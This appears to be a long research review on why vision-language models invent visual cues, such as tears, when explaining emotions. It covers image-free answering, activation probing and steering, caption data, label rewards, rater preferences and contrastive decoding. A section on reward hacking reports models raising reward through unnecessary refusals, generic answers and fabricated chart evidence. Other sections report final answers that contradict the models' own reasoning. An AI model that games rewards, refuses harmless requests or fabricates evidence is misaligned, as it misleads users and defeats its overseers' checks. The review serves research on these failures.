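A separate experiment tested four models on six well-known benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, though that figure includes lucky guesses. GPT-5.1, for instance, correctly answered 47.9% of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro (829) without images, compared with 76.0% with them. It therefore kept 63% of its accuracy, but choosing at random among the four options would have kept 33%.

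How well models score without images also depends heavily on the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that six open models scored only about 1% to 9% without images on a benchmark with controlled phrasing. GPT-6-astra did about as badly on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* without the pictures. A model with a low score may still have answered the questions, and its wrong answers may describe a nonexistent picture as confidently as its right ones.

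Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. The researchers suggest that when a model proceeds as if there were an image, it uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing openly. That may be right, but the new instruction also asked the model to write down its reasons, so the two conditions differed in more than one way. The researchers describe their explanation as an inference.

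The results come from models accessed through programming interfaces. Models in ordinary chat products reported the missing image more often, until the researchers added a line stating that there was one attachment.

*Mirage* shows that models can produce a convincing visual description with no visual input, but not how often models that are given an image produce descriptions that aren't based on it.

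### Traces inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied answers given with an image present by examining *activations*, the numbers that a model computes internally between input and output. They first ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image mirage-like if the two answers agreed and used very similar words, and not mirage-like if the answer without the image was that the model couldn't see one.

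They then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the activations. A probe might succeed merely by detecting the question's topic. To prevent this, they paired mirage-like answers with other answers, all given to paraphrases of the same question about the same image.

On radiology questions, the probes identified the label correctly 75.0% of the time in Ovis2.5-2B and 72.0% in Qwen3-VL-32B, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that read only the wording of the answers was correct about 62% and 59% of the time. The activations therefore contain some information about the label that the wording doesn't reveal.

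Probes that compared activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97.4% and 96.0%. These scores are less impressive than they look because the labels also come from comparing runs with and without the image.

The labels are a rough guide to whether the model used the image. Suppose a model answers that the woman on the bench is sad without the photograph, then gives the same answer with it, this time using her lowered head as evidence. It would get the same label as a model that ignored the photograph. The probe results are correlations, and Ben-Levi and colleagues did not change the activations to test whether the answers would change.

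The researchers hypothesize that mirage-like answers have two sources. The model may answer directly from the text, or it may form an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answer from that. The difference would matter for invented tears, because removing predictable questions from the training data might reduce answers that come from the text but not those that come from false visual content. The probes found no trace of mirage-like answers in the vision encoder or the projector, so the signal seems to arise in the language model. That result is consistent with either source. This study does not concern emotion either.

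### Emotion words that occur together

The most direct evidence on emotion comes from Zeng and colleagues, who examined pairs of emotion words in explanations by Qwen2.5-Omni, AffectGPT and R1-Omni. They measured how often the words in each pair usually occur together. In all three models, the pairs that their judge rejected were more concentrated among words that often occur together than the pairs it accepted. The pattern was strongest in R1-Omni, the smallest model.

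One explanation is that a model that has written "sad" adds "lonely" because the words often appear together, whether or not the person in the clip seems lonely. But emotions that appear together in text often occur together in life and may look alike, so a model could produce the same pattern by confusing similar emotions, without any influence from language. The finding is a correlation and concerns pairs like "sad" and "lonely", so it supports the account of "grieving" and "tears" only indirectly.

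Research on objects and behaviour has found similar correlations. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024) links invented objects and sounds to words that often occur together in pretraining data. *Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (2025) is closer to emotional cues because it deals with what people do. It reports that models invent more behaviour when two behaviours, or a behaviour and an object, commonly occur together.

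Models also tend to recognise an emotion better when its name is more common. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) tested models on 45 videos for each of 11 emotions. They compared the F1 score for each emotion with how often its name appears in English books. The correlation was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. These correlations are strong, but each rests on only 11 data points.

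Agarwal and colleagues argue that models favour common emotions because their training text does. However, contempt and helplessness may be harder to see than happiness. Two classifiers that read no text also did much worse on rare emotions, and one scored 0.70 for happiness and 0.18 for contempt. Those classifiers had seen fewer examples of the rare emotions in training, so their scores don't establish that these emotions are harder to see, but they do show that the pattern can arise without a language prior. The study also measures only labels, and a model can prefer "sadness" to "helplessness" without describing tears that the image does not show.

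### Do false cues lead to false conclusions?

Zeng and colleagues found that explanations usually move from observations to interpretations, and that false logic and conclusions tend to follow false claims about faces, bodies and voices. They call this snowballing. In one case, R1-Omni described a woman's raised eyebrows, widened eyes and aggressive tone, none of which the judge accepted, and concluded that she was angry, although she was sad.

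An emotion word can prompt a model to describe matching cues, as in "She is grieving, with tears", only if the word comes before the cues. If a model usually names the cues first, the question or the transcript may have suggested the emotion, or the model may have inferred it internally before writing about it.

The link between early and late errors is also a correlation. A dark or confusing clip would make a model more likely to misdescribe a face and to misjudge the emotion, even if neither mistake caused the other.

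An experiment with Zeng and colleagues' correction method comes closest to a causal test. For each sentence, a judge compares several candidates and keeps the one with the smallest share of unsupported claims. The model continues only from the selected sentences, so the rejected claims can't influence what follows. The table shows the share of unsupported claims with only this part of the method.

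| Model | Perception, before → after (%) | Psychological reasoning, before → after (%) | Conclusions only, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectGPT | 47.6 → 31.0 | 25.2 → 23.1 | 22.2 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 14.0 → 11.9 | 17.0 → 15.9 | 12.6 → 12.2 |
| R1-Omni | 42.2 → 38.5 | 40.6 → 37.9 | 46.0 → 45.0 |

AffectGPT's total rate fell from 32.4% to 25.3%, which Zeng and colleagues take as evidence that checking each sentence prevents snowballing. But AffectGPT's rate of false perception claims fell by about a third, while its rate of false conclusions fell by only about a twentieth. If false cues were causing most of the false conclusions, the rate of false conclusions should have fallen much more. The judge also screened the concluding sentences directly, so even the small improvement may have little to do with the cues.

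Snowballing probably happens in some explanations, as the case of the sad woman suggests, but most of these three models' unsupported conclusions seem to have another cause.

### How models represent emotions and abstract concepts

If a model's internal state can determine which emotion it names, changing that state should change the emotion named. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested this in six models. Their method, *activation steering*, finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept and then shifts the activations along it.

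A language model processes its input in a series of steps called layers. To find the direction for a concept at a given layer, the researchers took 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and averaged the differences between their activations *h*:

v = average of [h(image with the concept) − h(image without it)]

They then added *v* to the activations at that layer while the model described another image. GPT-4o judged whether the new description expressed the concept. Unlike the linear probes in *Mirage Probes*, this experiment is an intervention, because they changed the model's internal state and observed the effect on the output.

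Averaged over the six models, steering at the best layer succeeded 75.4% of the time for emotions, 58.7% for physical objects, 25.7% for visual styles and 25.3% for abstract concepts such as justice and danger. The researchers also measured how evenly the effect was spread over the layers, on a scale from 0 (one layer accounts for all of it) to 1 (all layers contribute equally). The table compares smaller and larger models from the same families.

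| Model | Emotion: success (%) | Emotion: spread | Abstract: success (%) | Abstract: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 90.0 | 0.306 | 30.4 | 0.307 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 87.3 | 0.314 | 36.0 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 55.6 | 0.525 | 17.4 | 0.299 |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 67.3 | 0.272 | 16.0 | 0.411 |

In both Gemma 3 models, steering towards emotions usually worked best in the middle layers, and steering towards abstract concepts worked best in the late ones. This pattern differed between model families. In both families, the larger model spread abstract concepts over more of its layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the extra depth helps larger models handle complex ideas, but this is tentative because it rests on only two comparisons. Larger models were not consistently easier to steer.

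The two tests differed in several ways, so comparing their results does not establish that models find emotions easier than abstract concepts. The emotion test used images from EmoSet, with pictures of contentment as the "without" images for every other emotion. The abstract-concept test used stock photographs, and its "without" images showed opposites, such as war for peace. The researchers asked models about the "emotional atmosphere" in the first test and the "deep meaning" in the second. The abstract concepts also included hope, shame and stress, which many people would call emotions.

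The emotion result is most relevant to mood because EmoSet includes landscapes and objects as well as faces. The study didn't test whether a model represents what a depicted person feels or intends.

The study shows that a change in a model's internal state can make it name an emotion that the picture had not led it to name. The language prior could then supply the cues that usually accompany that emotion. Nobody has shown this second step directly. Researchers could test it by steering a model towards sadness while it describes people photographed from behind, then counting the tears and furrowed brows it adds.

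### Captions that state a mood without evidence

A model may also learn to make unsupported claims from its training text. Agarwal and colleagues note that developers build image-text datasets mainly by collecting pictures from the web with their *alt text*, a short description in the page's code. People often write what a picture means to them without explaining why. Deng and colleagues chose the stock photography site Pexels because its contributors often tag their pictures with abstract keywords, but a keyword such as "hope" doesn't identify what in the picture is hopeful.

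Suppose the photographer captions the station picture "A widow waits for the train home". The photographer may have spoken to her, and the caption may be true, but the picture shows neither her loss nor her destination. A model trained on many captions like this learns to associate pictures with statements about people's lives and feelings that the pictures don't support. This would encourage excess certainty. It could also lead the model to invent cues when asked to justify its interpretation, because the captions never supplied any evidence and the model has to generate it from its language prior.

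Developers also train models on captions written by other models, which can pass on the captioning model's language prior. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) cites a generated caption that describes envelopes as "likely for mailing purposes", and attributes the phrase partly to how often "envelopes" and "mailing" appear together in text. The paper's four main categories of caption error are colour, spatial relationships, quantity and specific features, none of which obviously covers an unsupported description of mood.

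*Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) measures how many captions contain no false visual details and how many contain at most two. A caption that called the woman on the bench "heartbroken" might pass this check, because heartbreak isn't a visual detail. Filtering captions this way should reduce invented cues in the training data but could leave unsupported interpretations in place.

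Synthetic instruction data could make models more likely to describe cues that the image does not show. Answering a training question such as "Why does she look sad?" requires visual evidence, and if the model that writes the answer is given only a short caption, it has to make that evidence up. The model being trained then learns from this as an example of a good answer. Later training that rewards correct answers may strengthen the habit.

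All of this is plausible, but no one seems to have tested it directly. A fairly simple test would be to train two copies of one model on the same images, with captions of equal length. One set of captions would state only moods, and the other would connect each mood to a visible cue. Both copies would then explain pictures in which the person's face is hidden. If the copy trained only on moods invented more cues, the captions would be at least part of the cause. If both copies invented cues equally often, the more likely source would be the language model they started from.

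## How can rewards for correct answers encourage invented evidence?

Reinforcement learning could strengthen the habit of inventing cues, wherever a model first picked it up. Suppose most annotators said that the woman on the bench looks sad, and that the reward is 1 for the label "sad" and 0 for any other label. The model samples four answers in a GRPO group:

| Answer | Label | Cue cited | In the photograph? | Reward | Advantage |
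|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sad | Lowered head | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| B | Sad | Tears | No | 1 | +1 |
| C | Bored | Lowered head | Yes | 0 | −1 |
| D | Angry | Clenched jaw | No | 0 | −1 |

Answers A and B get the same advantage, so training reinforces the tears in B as strongly as the lowered head in A.

Developers use rewards like this for emotion. *Facial-R1* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model that explains facial expressions. One part of its reward is 1 if the emotion label matches the annotation and 0 otherwise. Other parts depend on the format and the facial movements the model lists. *AffectOmni* (2026) reports that models often overlook small facial movements and body language in their reasoning even when they name the right emotion. A reward for the label alone would reinforce that reasoning too.

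### When invented cues become more common

The table shows why training might fail to remove invented cues, but not why they would become more common. Answer D also cites an invented cue, and training makes D less likely. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 25%, and an update raises A and B to 30% and lowers C and D to 20%. Answers with invented cues make up 50% of the total both before the update (25 + 25) and after it (30 + 20).

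The outcome depends on what the wrong answers cite. If D had cited the lowered head, only B would contain an invented cue, and the share would rise from 25% to 30%. If C had cited a clenched jaw as well, the share would fall from 75% to 70%.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general rule for such side effects. It has the same form as the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. For a trait that one can read off the answer itself, the rule is

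change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here *s* is the trait, in this case 1 if the answer contains an invented cue and 0 otherwise. The weight ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. In the example, ω is 1.2 for A and B and 0.8 for C and D. If only B contains an invented cue, the covariance is (1.2 × 1) / 4 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is the rise of five percentage points.

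Invented cues become more common during training only if they appear more often in the answers that training reinforces than in the other answers, but they don't have to cause the reward.

Soubki and colleagues tested the rule by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. They then gave the trained models wrong hints. One of the three models trained with 50% accurate hints followed almost every wrong hint, as did two of three at 75% and two of three at 90%. Models trained with less accurate hints ended up ignoring them. The covariance accounted for the changes almost exactly.

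A stereotype could work like a hint when a model explains emotions. A person alone on a dark platform suggests sadness, and annotators who share this association will often choose "sad". If the same association leads the model to mention tears, those mentions will tend to coincide with reward. This is only an analogy, since the model in the experiment had half a billion parameters and was given no images.

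Rewards for correct answers could also discourage invented evidence. A model that falsely reports tears in a picture of a cheerful person may conclude that the person is sad and lose the reward. Training would then discourage the false observation along with the wrong answer. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) shows how strongly a false observation can affect an answer. When the researchers inserted false visual claims into the reasoning of ten models, the models recovered only 56.5% of the time on average, on 544 questions that all ten could otherwise answer.

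Whether label rewards encourage invented evidence probably depends on the picture. When the face is visible, accurate cues should help the model choose the right label, so inventing cues should reduce its reward. When the face is hidden, as on the platform, an accurate description fits several labels. An answer that leaves the emotion open may earn nothing, while an answer of "sad" backed by made-up evidence has a fair chance of a reward. Nobody seems to have measured the covariance between invention and reward for emotional images, so the claim that label rewards increase invention there is still only a plausible hypothesis.

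### Learning without the picture

Experiments on geometry show more directly that a model can earn rewards, and improve, without using images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a VLM with three billion parameters, on geometry problems. They used GRPO and rewarded correct answers in the required format. Some runs included the real diagrams, while others replaced them with a caption, a plain gray canvas or no image at all. The researchers then gave all the models the same test with real diagrams. The untrained model scored 17.5% on this test.

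| Supplied in training | Gain on the test (percentage points) | Share of the real-image gain |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 | 100% |
| Caption of the diagram | 17.1 | 72% |
| No image | 13.7 | 57% |
| Gray canvas | 12.5 | 52% |

For the 7B model, training on gray canvases produced 78% of the gain from real images (95% confidence interval: 64% to 92%). Learning to format answers doesn't explain all of this effect, because gray canvases still produced about half of the gain on questions where the untrained 3B model already gave a readable answer.

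The trained models did use the diagrams during the test. Without them, no model improved by more than five points. So a model can depend on an image when it answers even though it learned little from the images in training.

Training on real images can also weaken a visual skill. Ye and colleagues measured grounding by asking the model to read one coordinate of a named point on two plots that differed in that value. It got credit only if it read both correctly. They trained the 3B model on real diagrams for 400 steps, four times as long as before, and also let the vision encoder change. In two runs, its score on the geometry test rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. Its grounding accuracy started at 45.5%, rose slightly, and then fell to 40.7% and 41.3%.

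This loss does not always happen. The 7B model's grounding improved by 3.5 points in a shorter run with real images. But someone who looked only at the 3B model's geometry scores would have concluded that it was getting better at reading diagrams.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, obtained similar gains on four mathematical benchmarks. Training with blank images produced about half the usual average gain for the 3B model and 86% of it for the 7B model. The 7B model averaged 54.2% after training on randomly mismatched images and 53.5% after training on the correct ones.

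Zhang and colleagues point out that when a model reasons from invented visual details and happens to reach the right answer, the reward reinforces the whole chain of reasoning, including the invented details. But their results suggest that the models did not mainly learn to invent diagrams. If they had, those trained on blank images should have done better than normally trained models when tested on blank images, and they showed no clear advantage. The researchers conclude that the models learned general reasoning. Most chains with invented details led to wrong answers, so training discouraged them, and some of the rewarded chains contained sound reasoning from the text.

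Geometry questions often include angles and lengths that a model can learn to calculate with. "What is she feeling?" gives the model nothing similar to work with, so blind training has less reasoning to improve, and the figures of 52% and 78% probably don't apply to emotion. But emotion labels are easy to guess. With eight equally common labels, a model that ignores the image earns the reward 12.5% of the time, and it can do better by guessing the most common label if some are more common than others. In geometry, most wrong reasoning chains earn no reward because the answer has to be an exact number, whereas a model that invents a tear still earns the reward if the correct label is "sad".

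### Tasks that a model cannot solve without looking

Ye and colleagues propose keeping the reward but changing the questions. The correct answer should depend on the image, and the task should be neither too easy nor too hard to learn from.

The second property matters because GRPO learns about correctness only from groups with both right and wrong answers. If the model is right with probability *p*, a group of five answers contains both outcomes with probability

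1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

This is 94% when *p* is 0.5 but only 23% when *p* is 0.05.

To make the image necessary, the researchers drew plots of labelled points and asked questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" In one plot the lowest point is at (−1, −1), and in the paired plot it is at (6, −1). The question is the same for both plots, so a model that ignores the image can't answer correctly for both. Before training, the 7B model answered only 0.3% of the questions correctly without the plots.

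The model trained on plots with 8 or 12 points. Its accuracy on the main test, which used plots with 20 points, rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on gray canvases now produced almost no gain. Across four pairs of runs, the models trained on real images finished 35 points ahead on average. Their training also raised accuracy on the older grounding test from 76.8% to 94.8%.

In another experiment, which may be the most relevant to emotion, the researchers kept the plots but added a caption to each prompt from which the model could work out the answer. The model still earned nearly all the available reward, but its gain on the test with images alone fell from 32.3 points to 12.0. Emotion and intent datasets made from video often include a transcript, and Mullick and colleagues found that text alone was enough to identify the intent of most clips in two datasets. Training on such clips could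 teach a model to rely on the transcript instead of the face.

A version for emotion might pair the same question with two photographs of the same person in the same place, one with tears and one without. This would be harder to build than a coordinate plot, because natural pairs are rare and annotators would have to agree that changing the cue changes the emotion. It would also leave part of the problem unsolved, because the reward would still depend on the label. A model could detect the tears, answer "sad", and add a furrowed brow that neither photograph shows.

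The remedy can also reduce accuracy on other tasks. A model trained only on the plots scored 41.9% on a set of ordinary questions, compared with 50.9% before training. When plots made up a third of the training data, the drop did not occur, and the model kept over 80% of the visual gain.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding correct answers reduces invention when the questions are about what the image shows. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train three VLMs on questions about visible content, rewarding only correctness. Many of the questions asked the model to check or correct a claim. The rate of captions with invented objects, measured by CHAIR, fell for all three models, from 36.8% to 34.2%, 33.4% to 30.4% and 29.6% to 28.8%.

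The errors that remained after training may have been harder for people to spot. Ten participants judged sentences that the researchers had already found to contain errors, 100 from each version of one model. They detected 70% of the errors from the original model and 60% of those from the trained one. With so few sentences, the difference could partly be chance, but the examples make it plausible that the remaining errors were subtler. In one, training corrected a claim about which way someone was throwing but left a beanie described as a "black beret". An invented furrowed brow on a half-turned face is a similar error, and a reader would find it much harder to reject than an invented dog.

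### Rewards that are easy to satisfy

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing the task better. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied it mainly with questions about images that a model should either answer or, if answering would be risky, refuse. They trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL with three rewards:

- The *outcome-only* reward depends mostly on whether the model refuses. For a risky question, a refusal earns 3 points and an answer loses 3. For a harmless one, an answer earns 1.5 and a refusal loses 1.5. For an ambiguous one, a refusal earns 2 and an answer 0.5.
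- The *answer-aware* reward changes these amounts and adds points for using words from a reference answer. A response with a quarter of the reference's words gets half of those points.
- The *evidence-aware* reward adds points for mentioning things on a list of what the image shows. It deducts points for words that appear neither on the list nor in the reference answer.

All three also discourage long or repetitive responses. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged which responses showed reward hacking. The table shows the rates of hacking for questions that were clearly harmless or clearly risky.

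| Model size | Outcome-only (%) | Answer-aware (%) | Evidence-aware, keywords (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

When ambiguous questions were included, the smallest model's rate under the outcome-only reward rose to 48.1%. Larger models hacked less, but under the same reward the judge still scored 54.9% of the 32B model's responses below the model's responses from before reinforcement learning.

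In several settings, hacking was even more common among responses that received higher rewards than the model's earlier ones. Training reinforces behavior associated with higher rewards, so this pattern could make hacking spread.

Checking for evidence by keyword gave worse results than the answer-aware reward at every size. Yao and colleagues explain that a model can earn the reward by naming things in the image without using them. For example, it can add to a standard refusal that the image contains knives.

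The scoring formula suggests that such a check would penalize an invented cue only slightly. Suppose an explanation of the station photograph has 20 content words, one of them "tears", and names four of the 19 items on the evidence list. Including "tears" lowers its score by about 0.08 points. Naming two more items, such as the bag and the bench, raises the score by about the same amount, although neither is related to her feelings. If the reference answer also mentions tears, the invented cue doesn't lower the score at all.

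When the researchers replaced the keyword check with a judgement by a VLM, adding evidence to the reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that a check on visual evidence helps only if it is reliable. That seems sensible, but the comparison gives it only limited support because the two checks were used on different tasks, the keyword check on safety questions and the VLM check on charts. The same VLM also provided the training signal and judged the final results, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that this VLM accepts.

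The judge's instructions define hacking mainly as unnecessary refusals and generic answers, so these rates don't measure how often models invent evidence. The outcome-only reward encourages both behaviors, and it is cruder than a reward for the right emotion label because it never checks what an answer says. The closest match to the tears on the platform is a single example in which a model answers a question about a chart correctly but fabricates the visual evidence.

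The results for ambiguous questions apply better to emotion, because many emotional images are ambiguous. Adding such questions raised the smallest model's hacking rate by 5.5 points under the outcome-only reward, and by 9.0 points, to 36.7%, under the keyword check. An emotion reward that uses keywords to check for listed cues would probably have similar trouble with ambiguous photographs like the one of the platform.

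### Sound reasoning, wrong conclusion

A reward for the final label also gives the model no direct incentive to reach that label through its stated reasons. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, using questions about counting and spatial relations. As reinforcement learning continued, accuracy rose, but the models' final answers increasingly disagreed with the preceding reasoning. When the researchers started a model's reasoning with a false statement, the model sometimes chose the right option even though its reasoning supported another.

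Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer largely fixed the disagreement between them, but the reasoning can still cite invented cues. For example, "There are tears on her face, so she is sad" is consistent even if she has no tears.

The closest evidence on emotion is Zeng and colleagues' measure of how often models reach unsupported conclusions after sound logic. The table compares this rate with each model's rate of unsupported conclusions overall.

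| Model | Parameters | Unsupported conclusions, all (%) | Unsupported conclusions after sound logic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7B | 12.5 | 12.84 |
| AffectGPT | 7B | 22.2 | 21.26 |
| R1-Omni | 0.5B | 46.0 | 53.44 |

R1-Omni's developers trained it with rewards for correct emotion labels, but its rate of 53.44% may result from its small size rather than those rewards. It is about a fourteenth of the size of the other two models, and a model that small may be bad at drawing conclusions. AffectGPT is a fairer comparison with Qwen2.5-Omni because they are the same size. AffectGPT does worse by about eight points, so size can't explain the whole pattern. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and the gap between them isn't evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

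The two columns of percentages are also nearly equal for AffectGPT and Qwen2.5-Omni. When the logic was sound, their conclusions were hardly more reliable than usual, and R1-Omni's were less reliable. The columns may count slightly different things, claims in one and whole answers in the other, so small differences mean little. If the stated logic were producing the conclusion, good logic should lead to fewer bad conclusions. The weak connection therefore seems to exist in the general-purpose model too, and the three models differ mostly in how often their conclusions are wrong. Comparing R1-Omni with its version from before reinforcement learning would show whether the rewards contributed.

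### What raters prefer

Many questions about images have no single correct label, so developers train models with scores from human or model raters. These scores could link invented details to higher reward, which the label reward in the first example did not do. Suppose a judge scores the same four answers out of 10 and gives two extra points for a vivid detail such as tears or a clenched jaw. A and B get 6 and 8, and C and D get 2 and 4. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the advantages are +0.45, +1.34, −1.34 and −0.45. Training reinforces the invented tears in B three times as strongly as the lowered head in A. It also discourages the invented clenched jaw in D less than the accurate description in C, so invented cues become more common.

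Model raters seem to have this kind of preference. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs pairs of answers to questions about images and compared their choices with those of human annotators. One pair answered a question about the name of a park. The first answer correctly stated that the image doesn't show the name, while the second invented a name and claimed that the name appeared on a bench. The VLM chose the second answer, although it answered correctly when asked the question directly.

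The researchers call an answer more *informative* if it offers more explanation, facts or context, whether or not these are true. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people 59 percentage points less often when they preferred the less informative answer than when they preferred the more informative one. When the researchers made the answers equally long, the gap was still 44.6 points, so a preference for length explains only part of it. Without the image, GPT-4o's overall agreement with people fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%.

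This is good evidence about the model raters, but it can't show whether human raters also prefer unsupported detail, because Zou and colleagues treat the human choices as correct by definition. People chose the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs on that benchmark, perhaps because it was usually better, or perhaps because they also like detail. *NOBODY Was There* (2026) notes that human captions, too, sometimes mention people who are not in the image.

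Text-only tests suggest that models exaggerate whatever preferences they learn from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models trained to predict human preferences disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of its tests. Superficial features of style had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

Raters don't always favour confident answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analysed VLFeedback, a dataset of answers about images that GPT-4V rated. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. "Appears to be" occurred 381 times in preferred answers and 206 times in rejected ones, while forms of "suggest" occurred 549 and 321 times respectively. Training on these ratings might therefore reduce excess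 certainty.

Favoring answers with more hedging words wouldn't necessarily reduce invented cues. In explanations of emotion, "suggest" usually connects a cue with an interpretation, as in "the tears on her face suggest that she is grieving". That sentence hedges the grief but states the tears as fact. Counting hedging words therefore can't show whether the answers GPT-4V preferred contained more or fewer invented cues than the ones it rejected.

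## Can answers be corrected while they are being generated?

After training, developers can also try to keep invented details, such as tears, out of an explanation by changing how the model picks its words. Some methods compare the model's scores for the next word under different conditions. Others make the model check its own answer, or have a judge check each sentence before the model writes the next.

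### Subtracting the scores from a noisy picture

The best-known method is *visual contrastive decoding* (VCD), which Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. At each step, the model scores the next word twice, once with the real image and once with a copy covered in random noise. The noise makes a model fall back on what is usual. Given a picture of a black banana, models favoured "yellow" and "green" more strongly as the noise increased. A word that scores well even with the noisy copy is therefore suspect, and VCD lowers it relative to the others:

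VCD score = (1 + α) × score with the real image − α × score with the noisy image

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and Leng and colleagues normally used 1. In an example with invented scores, a model describing the station photograph has written "She is grieving, with" and is choosing between "tears" and "her", which would begin "her head lowered".

| Next word | Real image | Noisy image | VCD score | Probability before → after |
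|---|---|---|---|---|
| tears | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 62% → 31% |
| her | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 38% → 69% |

"Tears" came mostly from the text, so the noise hardly affects it. The lowered head came from the picture, and the noise hides it.

Subtraction alone could also favor nonsensical words. "Umbrella", with a score of 2.5 for the real image and −2.0 for the noisy one, would get 7.0 and be chosen. VCD therefore considers only words that have at least a tenth of the top word's probability given the real image, which rules out "umbrella".

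Two related methods replace the noisy copy. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024), keeps the image but adds a misleading prefix to the instruction and subtracts the resulting scores. M3ID, from *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024), removes the image and corrects more strongly as the answer gets longer. *CRoPS* (2026) gives the weight for the *t*-th token as e^(γt) − 1. With γ at 0.02, for example, the weight grows from 0.22 at the tenth token to 1.72 at the fiftieth. The increase fits the finding that later words in a description usually depend less on the image.

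### Mixed results on objects

VCD helps only if the noise costs the true word more than the false one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, write this as

change in the true word's lead = α × (true word's loss − false word's loss)

In the example, "her" loses 1.5 points and "tears" loses 0.2, so "her" gains 1.3 points on "tears" and goes from 0.5 behind to 0.8 ahead.

Leng and colleagues report gains of up to 7.4 points in F1 on the object test POPE, but a higher score does not prove that this mechanism works. When Chen and colleagues tested VCD, correct "yes" answers about objects in the image rose from 74.4% to 76.6%, but false "yes" answers about absent objects also rose, from 8.1% to 10.4%, and overall accuracy stayed at 83.1%. They also found that the rule against unlikely words reduces invented objects in captions, so some of the benefit of these methods may come from that rule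 rather than the subtraction. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that contrastive decoding does not reduce object hallucination.

Zhao and colleagues obtained conflicting results with LLaVA-1.5. VCD cut the share of captions with invented objects to 51.6%, from 58.3% with ordinary sampling. But on MMHal-Bench, where a GPT model grades free-form answers to 96 questions, VCD scored 1.33 and ICD 1.41, both worse than the 1.54 for ordinary sampling.

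### VCD on emotional explanations

Zeng and colleagues applied all three methods to models that explain emotions in video clips. The table shows the percentage of claims that their evaluator judged unsupported, among claims about perception (faces, bodies and voices) and among all claims.

| Method | AffectGPT: perception | AffectGPT: total | Qwen2.5-Omni: perception | Qwen2.5-Omni: total | R1-Omni: perception | R1-Omni: total |
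|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.55 | 32.43 | 14.02 | 16.10 | 42.16 | 41.28 |
| VCD | 46.02 | 32.38 | 15.50 | 15.74 | 48.71 | 44.72 |
| ICD | 37.35 | 29.97 | 13.88 | 14.60 | 44.67 | 41.24 |
| M3ID | 42.03 | 30.79 | 9.17 | 12.84 | 43.38 | 40.62 |

VCD made R1-Omni clearly worse and barely changed the other totals. ICD and M3ID did better, although they too raised R1-Omni's perception errors.

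Nobody has established why VCD fails on R1-Omni. One hypothesis is that the surroundings suggest the false cue. If noise hides the dusk and the empty platform, it might lower the score for "tears" from 5.0 to 3.0 and the score for "her" only from 4.5 to 3.5. VCD would then score "tears" at 7.0 and "her" at 5.5, raising the probability of "tears" from 62% to 82%. Another hypothesis is that R1-Omni barely detects small facial movements even in a clear picture. Noise would then remove little information about them, and VCD would give the true cue no advantage.

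With VCD, R1-Omni's error rate fell from 67.6% to 59.0% for claims about voices, but rose by about five points for claims about faces and nine for claims about bodies. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the errors arose simply because R1-Omni also receives sound and a transcript. If these remain available in the noisy run, VCD will penalise words that the speaker's voice supports.

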